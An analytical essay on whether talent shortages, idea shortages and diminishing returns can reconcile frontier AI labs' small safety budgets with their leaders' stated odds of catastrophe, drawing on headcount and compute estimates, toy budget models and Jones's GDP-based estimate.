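# Do talent shortages and diminishing returns explain low AI safety budgets?

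## The argument and the spending gap it tries to explain

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Several leaders of these companies have said publicly that AI could cause human extinction or a disaster of similar scale. AI researchers often call a person's estimate of the probability of such an outcome "p(doom)"; a plainer name is "catastrophe odds".

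The same companies appear to devote a small share of their staff and compute (the processing power used to train, run and study AI models) to preventing that disaster. Critics conclude that the leaders do not mean what they say. An economic reply is that alignment research is short of ideas, researchers and access to strong models, not money, so a leader could sincerely fear the worst and still see little point in a bigger budget. Whether this reply works depends partly on facts about hiring, donations and compute, and partly on logic that is easy to get wrong.

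### What lab leaders have said

The best-known estimate comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) on 17 September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really, really well, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Two years earlier, Fortune (2023) had quoted him giving a lower and vaguer figure, "maybe 10% or 20%". By September 2026 he preferred conditional estimates to a single number. In a CNN interview reported in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he said that he "used to talk" in unconditional probabilities because it was easy, and that the chance of things going wrong is "not all that high". He said the risk is very low if the industry takes the right path, and could be above 10% if it takes the wrong one.

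Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has put the risk as high as 20% (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). In September 2026, Fortune asked Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, about a 10% chance of extinction, and he said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. He added that companies and governments should act as though the risk were intolerable, "whether it's 10 or eight or six" (CNA, *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'*, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said the same month that the odds of human extinction within a decade are over 10%.

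These statements do not all concern the same event. Hubinger named extinction and a deadline. Amodei was asked about extinction, but his answer, "really, really badly", could include other outcomes, and he gave no date. Axios points out that "doom" includes both people using AI to build biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control. The difference matters for budgets because alignment research mostly addresses loss of control, so a leader who worried mainly about bioweapons would want to fund other work. Inside a lab, 10% can also be shorthand for "nobody knows, and this has never happened before".

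So the odds are uncertain, but they aren't small. Almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a plane or a nuclear reactor, and it's reasonable to ask what someone who believes AI poses that risk is doing about it.

### What the labs spend

Safety spending means money, staff time and compute used to reduce catastrophic risk. No lab's total is public, and the labs define "safety" differently.

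The best public measure is a headcount. Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column of 18 March, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson 2026), compares safety staff with total staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The labs declined to supply numbers, so Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to estimate them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. The full column, syndicated in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that 373 people out of more than 11,000 work full time on safety. It does not give a percentage, but these figures imply about 3.4%, or slightly less because 11,000 is a minimum.

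Glass.ai's estimate of 3.4% could be too high or too low. It looked at people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", at temporary fellows, and at outsiders who report software bugs for a reward. It also counted work on keeping chatbots from sending users into psychosis, which is worth doing but has little to do with extinction. All of that pushes the number up, but a search of public profiles will also miss people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, and Anthropic said that the figure of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI. None of them offered a better figure. For the true share to be a fifth of all staff, Glass.ai would have to have missed five safety workers for every one it found. That seems a lot, although Anthropic says safety is part of the work of all its key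 teams, which a headcount can't capture.

A headcount also leaves out compute, which may be the largest expense in AI research. Companies rarely disclose how they allocate compute, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, includes a breakdown. Safety work took about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This is Anthropic's own estimate for a single week. It also excludes compute used to serve paying customers, so safety work's share of the company's total compute would be lower.

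Six per cent is a small share of Anthropic's research compute but a large amount of money. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate. One per cent of that annual figure is almost as much as the $433 million Anthropic spent on compute in the whole of 2023. Outsiders cannot calculate the safety share exactly in dollars because they do not know how the bill divides between research and serving customers. If half went to research, 6% of that half would be about $1.2 billion a year; if a quarter did, the safety share would be about $600 million. Neither sum includes salaries.

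Estimates of safety spending also depend on what is counted. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring of its systems adds about 20% to its compute costs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. (This 20% is unrelated to the fifth of its compute that OpenAI promised to safety research in 2023.) If the overhead is added on top of the compute being monitored, monitoring takes one-sixth of the combined total. Counting it as safety spending gives a large figure, while counting only research leaves it out. Either choice is defensible, because monitoring may well stop an accident this year but does less to show how to build a trustworthy successor. Work that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully is just as hard to classify, because customers pay for it and safety researchers want it too.

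Publications are the easiest thing to count but probably the worst guide to safety spending. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. Its author had a language model, Gemini-Flash-3, read each title and assign probabilities to the labels safety, capabilities and other. The author then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. Anthropic's curve fell, which the author calls the biggest surprise in the data. Less of the company's research might concern safety, or, as the author acknowledges, its product side might be posting more. The count also missed a separate blog where Anthropic publishes many of its alignment results.

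A more serious problem with the measure is that labs keep most of the research that improves their best models private, while safety results are often safe to share. Safety can therefore make up a large share of a company's published research even when the company's effort goes overwhelmingly into capabilities. The study's author says its main fault is that it counts every output equally, whether a front-page blog post or one more paper in an index.

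The public evidence suggests that safety gets a single-digit percentage of staff and research compute, the two measures that track inputs. It does not support a precise total for safety spending, let alone an estimate of how much of that money goes to alignment research in the strict sense.

### The inference and the reply

The critics' principle, as Olson puts it, is that "the real measure comes from where they put their money". If a leader says that AI has a 10% or 25% chance of ending in catastrophe and believes it, critics argue, the company should be putting a large part of its resources into preventing that. Since it puts in only a small part, they conclude that the leader doesn't believe the estimate or doesn't much care. Some people also suggest a motive for giving such odds. Axios reported that when Hubinger gave his in September 2026, part of the public took them for fear marketing,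 because Anthropic was weeks away from selling its shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion.

The logic of this argument is fine. If belief brings spending, and the spending is missing, then so is the belief. All the weight falls on the second step, and that is the step the economic reply attacks. The reply has four premises:

1. A sincere leader funds safety research until the next dollar is no longer worth its cost.
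2. Past a modest budget, the next dollar buys little alignment progress.
3. This is because ideas, researchers or access to strong models are short.
4. Money cannot quickly relieve those shortages.

If all four hold, low budgets can coexist with sincere high odds.

The first premise is about the marginal return, which is the reduction in risk that the next dollar buys, rather than the average return. A lab's first fifty alignment researchers might be the best investment it ever made while the fifty-first adds almost nothing, and a leader deciding on next year's budget should care about the fifty-first. The premise is hard to dispute as economics, but the word "cost" is its weak point. Amodei told CNN that if his side of the industry goes too slowly, "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", which would make a bad outcome very likely. A leader who thinks this way will see every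 chip taken from capability research as a danger in itself, and he may be correct. But if the person whose sincerity is in question can set the cost that high, almost any safety budget, even zero, passes the premise's test.

The second premise is that returns diminish, meaning that the marginal return falls as spending rises. Nearly every activity has diminishing returns eventually. The reply works only if returns diminish steeply and start doing so at or below what labs spend today. This is an empirical claim, and the general observation that "research has diminishing returns" does not establish it.

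The third premise gives the reason. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits output, so that adding more of the other inputs helps little. If a lab has ten people who can think up and lead a good alignment project, and each already has as many chips and assistants as they can use, more chips would sit idle. The binding constraint in that lab is people. In another lab it might be ideas worth testing, if there are plenty of able people but nothing promising for them to work on.

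Limited access to strong models is a stranger constraint, because a frontier lab owns its models. If its safety staff cannot get enough time on them, that is a management decision, which management can change. The shortage is a valid excuse for a leader only if the models that the research needs do not exist yet. For instance, a leader might be counting on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the work, and see little use in paying people now for what a later model could do better.

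Most of the argument depends on the fourth premise. If a lab can end a shortage by paying more, the shortage only means that researchers are expensive, and a frightened leader should pay the higher price. A talent constraint in the strict sense is a shortage of suitable researchers that higher pay cannot quickly end. The corresponding idea for a whole field is absorptive capacity, the amount of money the field can spend in a year without a sharp fall in the value of what it funds. Charities face the same limit. A donor with a billion dollars may have too few grantmakers, the people who find, check and approve projects on a donor's behalf, to give it away well.

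The word "quickly" matters to the premise. Suppose it takes three years to turn a good physicist into a good alignment researcher. Then no salary offer will fill the gap by next spring, and the premise holds for a single year's budget. But Amodei was already talking about a 10% or 20% risk in 2023. A leader who believed those odds then, and knew that researchers were scarce, had time to start training them. The premise can therefore excuse a low budget in a given year much more easily than a low budget year after year.

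The conclusion is only that low spending and sincere belief can go together. A cynic who quotes high odds to impress investors would also spend little, so the reply blocks the critics' inference without giving anyone a reason to trust the leader. The argument also applies only to alignment research. A shortage of alignment ideas doesn't explain a small budget for monitoring or security, where a lab may already know what it wants and only have to pay for it.

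### Proportional, rising, large

People who defend low budgets often slide between three claims about how spending relates to catastrophe odds. They differ a lot in strength.

The mildest claim, which is surely right, is that spending need not be proportional to the odds. A leader who puts the odds at 25% need not spend two and a half times as much as one who puts them at 10%. Similarly, a town that learns its yearly flood risk is 20% rather than 10% does not build a wall twice as high, because the right height depends on the water level and the price of bricks. But critics can accept this without weakening their case, since their complaint was not about the ratio.

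A bolder claim is that spending need not rise at all with the odds of catastrophe. This holds if the next dollar buys no reduction in risk, however great the danger. But if it buys even a little, a more worried leader should spend at least somewhat more, because a small cut in risk is usually worth more when there is more risk to cut. Premise 2 is only that the next dollar buys little, so it doesn't establish the bolder claim. Formal models don't settle the matter in general, though *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) simulates a lab in which the rule for *where* to find extra safety compute is the same at catastrophe odds of 25% and 75%.

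The defence depends on the last claim, that spending need not be *large*. That claim doesn't follow from either of the others. Suppose the only alignment programme with any chance of working cost $10 billion, and more money added nothing. Leaders who put the odds at 10% should then spend the same amount as leaders who put them at 25%. The budget would be enormous, even though it was not proportional to the odds and did not rise with them. A budget could also rise steeply with the odds and stay tiny, if very little were worth buying even at high odds.

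Whether a safety budget is "large" also depends on the measure, and the two sides tend to use different ones. Critics cite shares, while the defence concerns absolute amounts, because absorptive capacity is a dollar amount that does not grow merely because a lab's revenue does. A hypothetical safety programme costing $100 million a year would have equalled 23% of Anthropic's compute bill for 2023, but would equal 0.25% of the bill for 2026, at the annual rate that You gives. The share would fall by a factor of about ninety with no change in safety spending or in anyone's view of the danger.

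That helps the defence explain the low percentages but weakens it in another way. For a company whose compute spending quadruples each year, a speculative $100 million project is a much smaller sacrifice than it was in 2023, and a leader who believes there is a 10% chance of catastrophe should be willing to fund far less promising safety projects. The richer the lab gets, the closer to worthless additional safety spending has to be to justify a small budget.

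## Why the right budget depends on what the next dollar buys

A leader who follows premise 1 keeps adding to the safety budget until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected loss. How fast the benefits of research diminish affects both where that point lies and how much the leader's catastrophe odds change the budget. A small model shows how two leaders can agree that returns diminish and still arrive at very different budgets. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real values for alignment research.

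### When returns fade quickly

Let p be the odds of catastrophe if the leader funds no safety research, L the loss in dollars if the catastrophe happens, and s the amount the leader spends on research. Let e be the largest share of the risk that research can ever remove, and k the scale, in dollars, at which returns fade. The leader wants to make the expected loss plus the research bill as small as possible:

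`pL[1 − e(1 − exp(−s/k))] + s`

Here exp is the exponential function, and e is the removable share, not the mathematical constant. With no spending, the expected loss is pL. As s grows, the loss falls towards a floor of pL(1 − e). Each additional k dollars removes about 63% of the remaining removable risk.

One more dollar of research cuts the expected loss by (pLe/k) × exp(−s/k), and it costs a dollar. Setting the two equal and solving for s gives the best budget:

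`s* = k ln(pLe/k)`

If pLe is below k, even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss, and the best budget is zero.

Suppose the loss is $1 trillion, research can remove a fifth of the risk (e = 0.2), and k is $1 billion. A leader who puts the odds at 5% should spend $2.3 billion, and one who puts them at 25% should spend $3.9 billion. Multiplying the odds by five raises the budget only 1.7 times, because the budget grows with the logarithm of p and a fivefold increase in p always adds $1.6 billion. The extra spending achieves little because the first $2.3 billion already removes 90% of the risk that research can remove, and the next $1.6 billion raises that to 98%.

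Defenders of low budgets seem to have a world like this in mind, and they are right that high odds wouldn't call for a proportionally high budget there.

### When returns fade slowly

Now suppose that research reduces the risk along a different curve, with the same L and k:

`risk = p(1 + s/k)^−a`

The exponent a measures how strongly research bites. The same reasoning as before gives a best budget of

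`s* = k[(apL/k)^(1/(1+a)) − 1]`

With a = 0.1, the leader at 5% should spend $3.3 billion and the leader at 25% should spend $17.7 billion. The budget rises slightly more than fivefold when the probability rises fivefold.

| Catastrophe odds | Best budget if returns fade quickly | Best budget if returns fade slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 10% | $3.0 billion | $7.1 billion |
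| 25% | $3.9 billion | $17.7 billion |

Returns diminish on both curves. If they fade quickly, the first billion dollars removes 12.6% of the risk and the second removes 4.7%. If they fade slowly, the first removes 6.7% and the second 3.7%. Slow-fading research therefore removes less risk at first, but after $10 billion the totals are almost the same, at 21% for slow-fading research and 20% for fast-fading research. For a leader at 25%, the tenth billion prevents about $1.9 billion of expected loss if returns fade slowly and about $4 million if they fade quickly.

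The slow curve has some theoretical support. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources. If a problem might take $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion to solve, and you can't tell which, each tenfold increase in spending has a similar chance of solving it. The slow curve is close to logarithmic when a is small. With exactly logarithmic returns, the best budgets would be $4 billion and $24 billion, so the odds would matter even more.

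*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) uses the same family of curves to work out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of data. One of its two curves has the slow-fading form, but with an exponent of at least 1. Setting a = 1 in the illustration gives budgets of $6.1 billion and $14.8 billion, so five times the odds justifies about 2.4 times the spending. The extremes in the table are far apart, and where alignment research falls between them depends on how soon a lab would run out of good ideas and good people to fund.

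### Low returns and diminishing returns

"Diminishing returns" means that each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, though people often use the term to mean that extra spending achieves little. Returns can diminish steeply after starting high, and they can also be low from the first dollar without diminishing.

If the potential loss is $1 trillion, a billion dollars of research pays for itself by cutting the odds of that loss by 0.1 percentage points. A poor programme might have low but constant returns, with each billion cutting the odds by 0.11 points until spending reaches $50 billion. In an excellent programme, the first billion might cut the odds by three points, while later billions would do nothing. A leader facing 10% odds should spend $50 billion on the poor programme, if it is the only one on offer, and $1 billion on the excellent one.

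*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* uses a definition from charity evaluation, in which tractability is the share of a problem that you would expect to solve by doubling the resources devoted to it. If one doubling solves 10% of a typical problem, then a problem one-tenth as tractable needs ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10%. Returns per dollar diminish at the same rate in both problems, because each doubling costs twice as much as the last, but they are much lower in the second.

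Low returns do justify small budgets, but the right budget still depends on the odds of disaster. If a falls from 0.1 to 0.01 on the slow-fading curve, a leader who puts those odds at 5% should spend nothing, while one who puts them at 25% should spend $1.5 billion. Unproductive alignment research alone can therefore explain why a budget is small, but not why it should be equally small for someone who thinks disaster is five times as likely.

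### When the odds are high because the problem is hard

So far p has changed while everything else stayed fixed, but a person's beliefs about p and e can be related. Someone might put p at 25% because they think that known alignment methods won't work and that research on better ones probably won't either. In that case e falls as p rises.

The best budget on the fast-fading curve depends on p multiplied by e, which is the number of percentage points of risk that research could remove. That number is one for a leader who puts the odds at 5% and the removable share at 20%, and also for one who puts them at 25% and 4%, so the best budget for both is $2.3 billion. If the more pessimistic leader thinks research can remove only 1% of the risk, the best budget drops to $0.9 billion, and below 0.4% it is zero.

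Gordon and Loeb found the same pattern in their other curve, on which very exposed data are extremely expensive to protect. In their example, with $400,000 at stake, the firm should spend money on protection only if an attack has between about a 10% and a 70% chance of succeeding. They excluded catastrophic losses because their model treats a gamble and its average outcome as equally good, and they noted that a decision-maker who disliked risk would spend more. So their result shows only that the best level of spending *can* fall as danger rises.

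Their paper also finds that, on either curve, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. *Investing in Cybersecurity* reports that mathematicians later extended this rule to many other curves and that other researchers found exceptions. The ceiling gives the defence little help because it is so high. With a 5% chance of losing $1 trillion, 37% of the expected loss is more than $18 billion.

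Research can also reduce the chance of catastrophe by less when that chance starts very high, purely because of arithmetic. In Gan's simulated lab, the same safety budget cuts the chance from 75% to 51% in a high-risk scenario and from 25% to 14% in a milder one. In both, research roughly halves the hazard, meaning the danger added up over the whole period. Tripling the starting chance makes the reduction about twice as large, at 24 percentage points instead of 11. If the chance started at 99%, halving the hazard would lower it only to 90%, a reduction of nine points. These scenarios rest on judgments, not on measurements of any lab, but the arithmetic holds wherever danger accumulates in this way.

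A leader can therefore think catastrophe is very likely and still spend little on safety research without contradicting himself. But this defence fits some leaders much better than others. Dario Amodei told CNN that the risk is very low if the industry takes the right path, so he evidently thinks most of it can be removed, though perhaps not by research alone. A leader who considers the problem intractable also has to explain why he is building the technology, and whether the money should go to something other than research.

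### The company's loss and the world's loss

A loss of $1 trillion is a reasonable estimate of what a frontier lab's shareholders could lose, given Anthropic's expected valuation of up to $2 trillion. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so human extinction would cost them the same amount of money as bankruptcy. The world would lose far more. US agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. By that measure, the lives of 340 million Americans alone are worth $3,400 trillion.

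If returns diminish quickly, replacing the company's loss with this figure raises the best budget for a leader at 5% from $2.3 billion to $10.4 billion. If they diminish slowly, the best budget rises from $3.3 billion to about $7 trillion, nearly a quarter of what the United States produces in a year. The curve is made up and can't be trusted at budgets that large, but the calculation shows why it matters whose loss a leader considers.

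It also exposes a gap in the critics' argument. A small budget might mean that the leader's real p is low, but it might equally mean that he believes the high p and makes decisions based on the company's L. In that case he would be sincere about the odds. His choice would still reflect badly on him, and the critics had already allowed for a leader who doesn't much care.

Economists expect companies to behave this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little reason to invest in reducing them. A catastrophe is different because it would also harm the company. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two firms racing to deploy a dangerous technology. If it caused a catastrophe, both firms would lose the same amount. Even a firm that fully counts its own loss deploys too early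 from society's point of view, because it ignores the other firm's loss. The gap between the firm's loss and society's is much wider when the eight billion people outside the two firms are included.

Besides the size of the loss, competition for a commercial prize separates a lab's interests from everyone else's. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, simulates three labs going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that beats top human experts at everything. The labs take 18 months when they race, but would take 69 under a common rule chosen to suit all three. They go faster when racing because each lab bears only part of the danger it adds and each wants to win the prize. When full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, competition for the prize explains 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two orders in which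 the two forces can be removed. When the chance is 25%, it explains 44%, and the danger that labs impose on one another explains the rest.

Gan's model holds the labs' safety effort fixed and lets them choose only their speed, so it can't be used to work out the right research budget. It also leaves out losses to anyone but the labs, even under the common rule. But it gives us reason to doubt that making leaders care about the whole world's loss would be enough by itself, because a leader who fears losing the race has a separate motive to keep compute in capability research.

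The head of an AI company would die along with everybody else in an extinction, but that personal risk doesn't close the gap. Harris (2018), in *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance*, describes a researcher creating a dangerous new virus, who is careful because an accident could kill them and their colleagues. But if the accident could start a pandemic, hundreds of millions of other lives are at stake, and Cotton-Barratt argues that nobody can be expected to adjust their care by the right amount. Someone who kills five people by accident already feels extremely bad, and can't feel a hundred million times worse. The same limit would apply to the head of an AI company, however sincere.

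### Jones's estimate for the United States

The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the most developed attempt to include society's loss in the calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of about 0.3%. To limit that risk, the United States in effect gave up economic activity worth about 4% of its gross domestic product. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. If the response to Covid was reasonable, a similar sacrifice for AI might be too.

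Jones gives the pandemic comparison little weight because the pandemic was short and, he says, there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. His main argument uses the value of life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If spending eliminated the risk entirely, it would be worth giving up 5–10% of income every year for 10 to 20 years.

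Of course it wouldn't, so the model needs an assumption about how well spending works. Jones writes the risk of extinction after spending x per person as

`δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ exp(−αNx)`

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, N is the number of people and α is the effectiveness of the money. This is the fast-fading curve with different letters, where δ₀ is p, φ is e and 1/α is k. To set α, Jones assumes in his baseline that spending a year of the country's GDP on the problem would eliminate half of the removable risk. If the starting risk is 1% and half of it is removable, that spending lowers the risk to 0.75%.

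That sounds like a terrible bargain, and yet the model recommends spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones's main table varies one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 1% risk, half of it removable, ten years to act | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
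| Only 20% of the risk removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Five years to act | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Twenty years to act | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

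The selfish baseline gives no weight to people who don't exist yet. Spending rises with the risk, but less than proportionally. Doubling the risk from 0.5% to 1% nearly doubles the budget, and doubling it again to 2% raises it by about half. More effective research can lower the budget. Spending is lower when a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk than when it removes 50%, because less money is needed.

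The best budget in the model can also be zero. Under Jones's approximation, this happens when ξ × T × WTP is below 1, where ξ is the fraction of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and WTP (willingness to pay) is the value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. A starting risk of 0.1% would have the same result. Both are examples of the rule that a leader should spend nothing when pLe is below k.

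Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random, with starting risks from 0% to 2%. The average best budget was 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of runs, so he claims that this much is worthwhile in most scenarios. In 33% of runs, the best budget was zero. When starting risks ranged up to 10%, spending at least 1% was justified in 86.5% of runs, and the best budget was zero in 12.8%.

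By those figures, the best budget in Jones's model is either zero or at least 1% of GDP in more than 98% of the main simulations. The model therefore rarely supports modest safety spending, which is what the defence of the labs needs to justify. By January 2026 Jones was putting the minimum at 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year, and he told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

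Judith Chevalier (2025), commenting on the paper in *Existential AI risk*, calls its core conclusion seemingly incontrovertible but doubts that governments will act on it. She looks at asteroids, which could also kill everyone. By her rough estimate, US spending of about $3 billion cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's ten-year horizon implies. One likely reason for the low spending is that a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone else for free, as would a country or lab that paid for alignment research.

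Her example also weakens the critics' inference. In a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, so the country's underspending on it evidently doesn't show that its citizens doubt the threat from asteroids.

### How much money the field could absorb

Jones's recommended spending is so large, even though returns on his curve fade quickly, because his k is very large. If a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk, k is about 1.4 years of GDP, or roughly $40 trillion, compared with $1 billion in the illustration. His baseline spending is more than $4 trillion a year from the first year, with no period for the field to grow. In effect, he assumes that absorptive capacity is practically unlimited relative to the size of today's AI safety field.

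That assumption fails for research because talent is scarce. A field that employs at most a few thousand people can't turn $4 trillion a year into knowledge, and it's doubtful that it could do so with even the 1% minimum. Under Jones's odds and value of life, spending could save American lives worth about $11 trillion in expectation. If only k changes, the best budget is about $9 billion over the whole decade, or $0.9 billion a year, when k is $1 billion. It rises to $7 billion a year when k is $10 billion and $47 billion a year when k is $100 billion. Raising k from $1 billion to $10 billion therefore increases the budget nearly eightfold, while multiplying the odds by five with k at $1 billion increases it by less than a fifth. When returns diminish quickly, the best budget depends far more on how much money the field can absorb than on p(doom).

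Jones could reply that his money need not go to researchers. The 4% of GDP that Covid cost was mostly output that people gave up, which required no hiring. The possible strategies in Jones's slides from August 2025 include slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, for example in medical research. A talent shortage would not limit how much output a country could give up by slowing down. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari asks what the investment would consist of, and notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops. He put all US investment in AI at only about 1% of GDP, so Jones's baseline safety budget would be about sixteen times that investment.

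Another doubt is whether safety spending always reduces risk. A commenter on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose title means "by more than a factor of a thousand", asked how much risk reduction per dollar Jones had assumed, and added that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. In Jones's simulations, spending a year's GDP removes between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, so they include cases where spending has no effect but none where it increases risk. If some safety work speeds up dangerous capabilities, as these critics believe, his averages are too high.

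Because training researchers takes years, k should also be much larger for Jones's decade than for next year's budget. If k is $1 billion, the best annual budget for the whole United States would be close to what Anthropic's safety compute alone may cost. If k is $10 billion, the best budget would be several times as large.

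## Ideas as the limit on alignment research

Returns to alignment research might diminish after a small budget because the field is short of ideas. A field has an idea constraint when nobody in it knows which experiments or theories would solve its problem. A lab might easily hire able people and buy chips for them, but they would mostly repeat or elaborate existing work, so the extra money would lead to more papers but improve safety very little.

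### Yudkowsky's billion dollars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this case bluntly. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), he listed 43 reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone.

He thinks alignment is possible. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he writes, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares alignment today to the early decades of neural networks, when most networks used a fragile function called a sigmoid. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. In his view, alignment lacks simple ideas of this kind, and researchers can't find them by the usual trial and error because the first serious error with a dangerous system would kill everyone.

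In item 38 on the list, Yudkowsky claims that most people in AI safety choose problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that the field couldn't recognise real progress if it happened. He argues that a billion dollars in funding would therefore produce "mostly noise", which would drown out what little progress others were making.

In item 40, he argues that paying $5 million each to people with brilliant records in other fields wouldn't produce great alignment work, because they earned those records where it was quickly obvious whether a result was right and may not do as well without that feedback. He adds that they wouldn't know where the real difficulties lie, and that neither they nor their funders could tell good work from bad. He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially those in their twenties, are more likely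 than a random person to contribute.

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team reviewed the list later that year in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Item 38 was among those that divided them most, and two said they couldn't evaluate it because the answer depends on who counts as part of the field. The only comment on item 40 was "Not sure (what have we tried?)", which is a fair question because Yudkowsky describes no trial in which somebody paid such people and got nothing useful. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reassesses the earlier items against four years of AI progress, but its author, who isn't an alignment researcher, declined to judge those about the state of the field.

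### Bad judgment can waste good ideas

Yudkowsky claims that good ideas are rare and that nobody can reliably identify them. The second problem would limit spending even if good ideas were common.

A hypothetical funder receives 100 proposals, each costing $1 million. Ten are good and would each prevent $5 million of expected loss, while the rest would achieve nothing. A perfect reviewer would fund only the ten good ones. A fallible reviewer who approves 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones would fund 8 good proposals and 18 bad ones, spending $26 million to prevent $40 million of expected loss, which is still worthwhile.

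Then people hear that money is available, and the next round brings 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are good. The same reviewer now approves 212 proposals. Although the number of good ideas has doubled, the programme is no longer worth running, because it spends $212 million to prevent $80 million of loss.

With these invented numbers, good projects are worth only five times their cost. At the $1 trillion loss used earlier, a billion dollars spread over 1,000 projects would pay for itself even if 999 were useless, provided the other one cut the odds of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. So even if Yudkowsky is right that the money would buy mostly noise, spending it could still be a good decision.

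His argument for not spending the money also assumes that nobody can pick out the one good project from the rest even after it's finished, so no lab will adopt its method and nobody will build on it. That is much harder to believe than the claim that funders can't predict which projects will succeed. Funders in every science predict badly, but fields still make progress because researchers can usually recognise a good result once they have it.

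Alignment may be worse off than most sciences. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, an essay from the GPT-3 era, describes funders who rely on credentials, past work and expert opinion, and who can end up favouring safe bets. One commenter argued that a more basic problem is that researchers don't yet know how to frame alignment or divide it into parts. On this view, nobody can write a textbook for new researchers, and organisations struggle to absorb more staff because they don't know how to split up the work.

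The essay suggests much more thorough vetting, such as talking with an applicant every day for a week or spending four days on a single proposal. A lab can pay for that, so money can relieve part of the problem. But careful vetting mostly weeds out frauds and weak plans, and it won't help much if the best available judge doesn't know what a solution would look like.

### Falling research productivity

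Economists have better data on whether ideas run out in other fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two numbers:

`growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers`

If growth stays constant while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper reports the same pattern in farming, where crop yields grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009 while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop.

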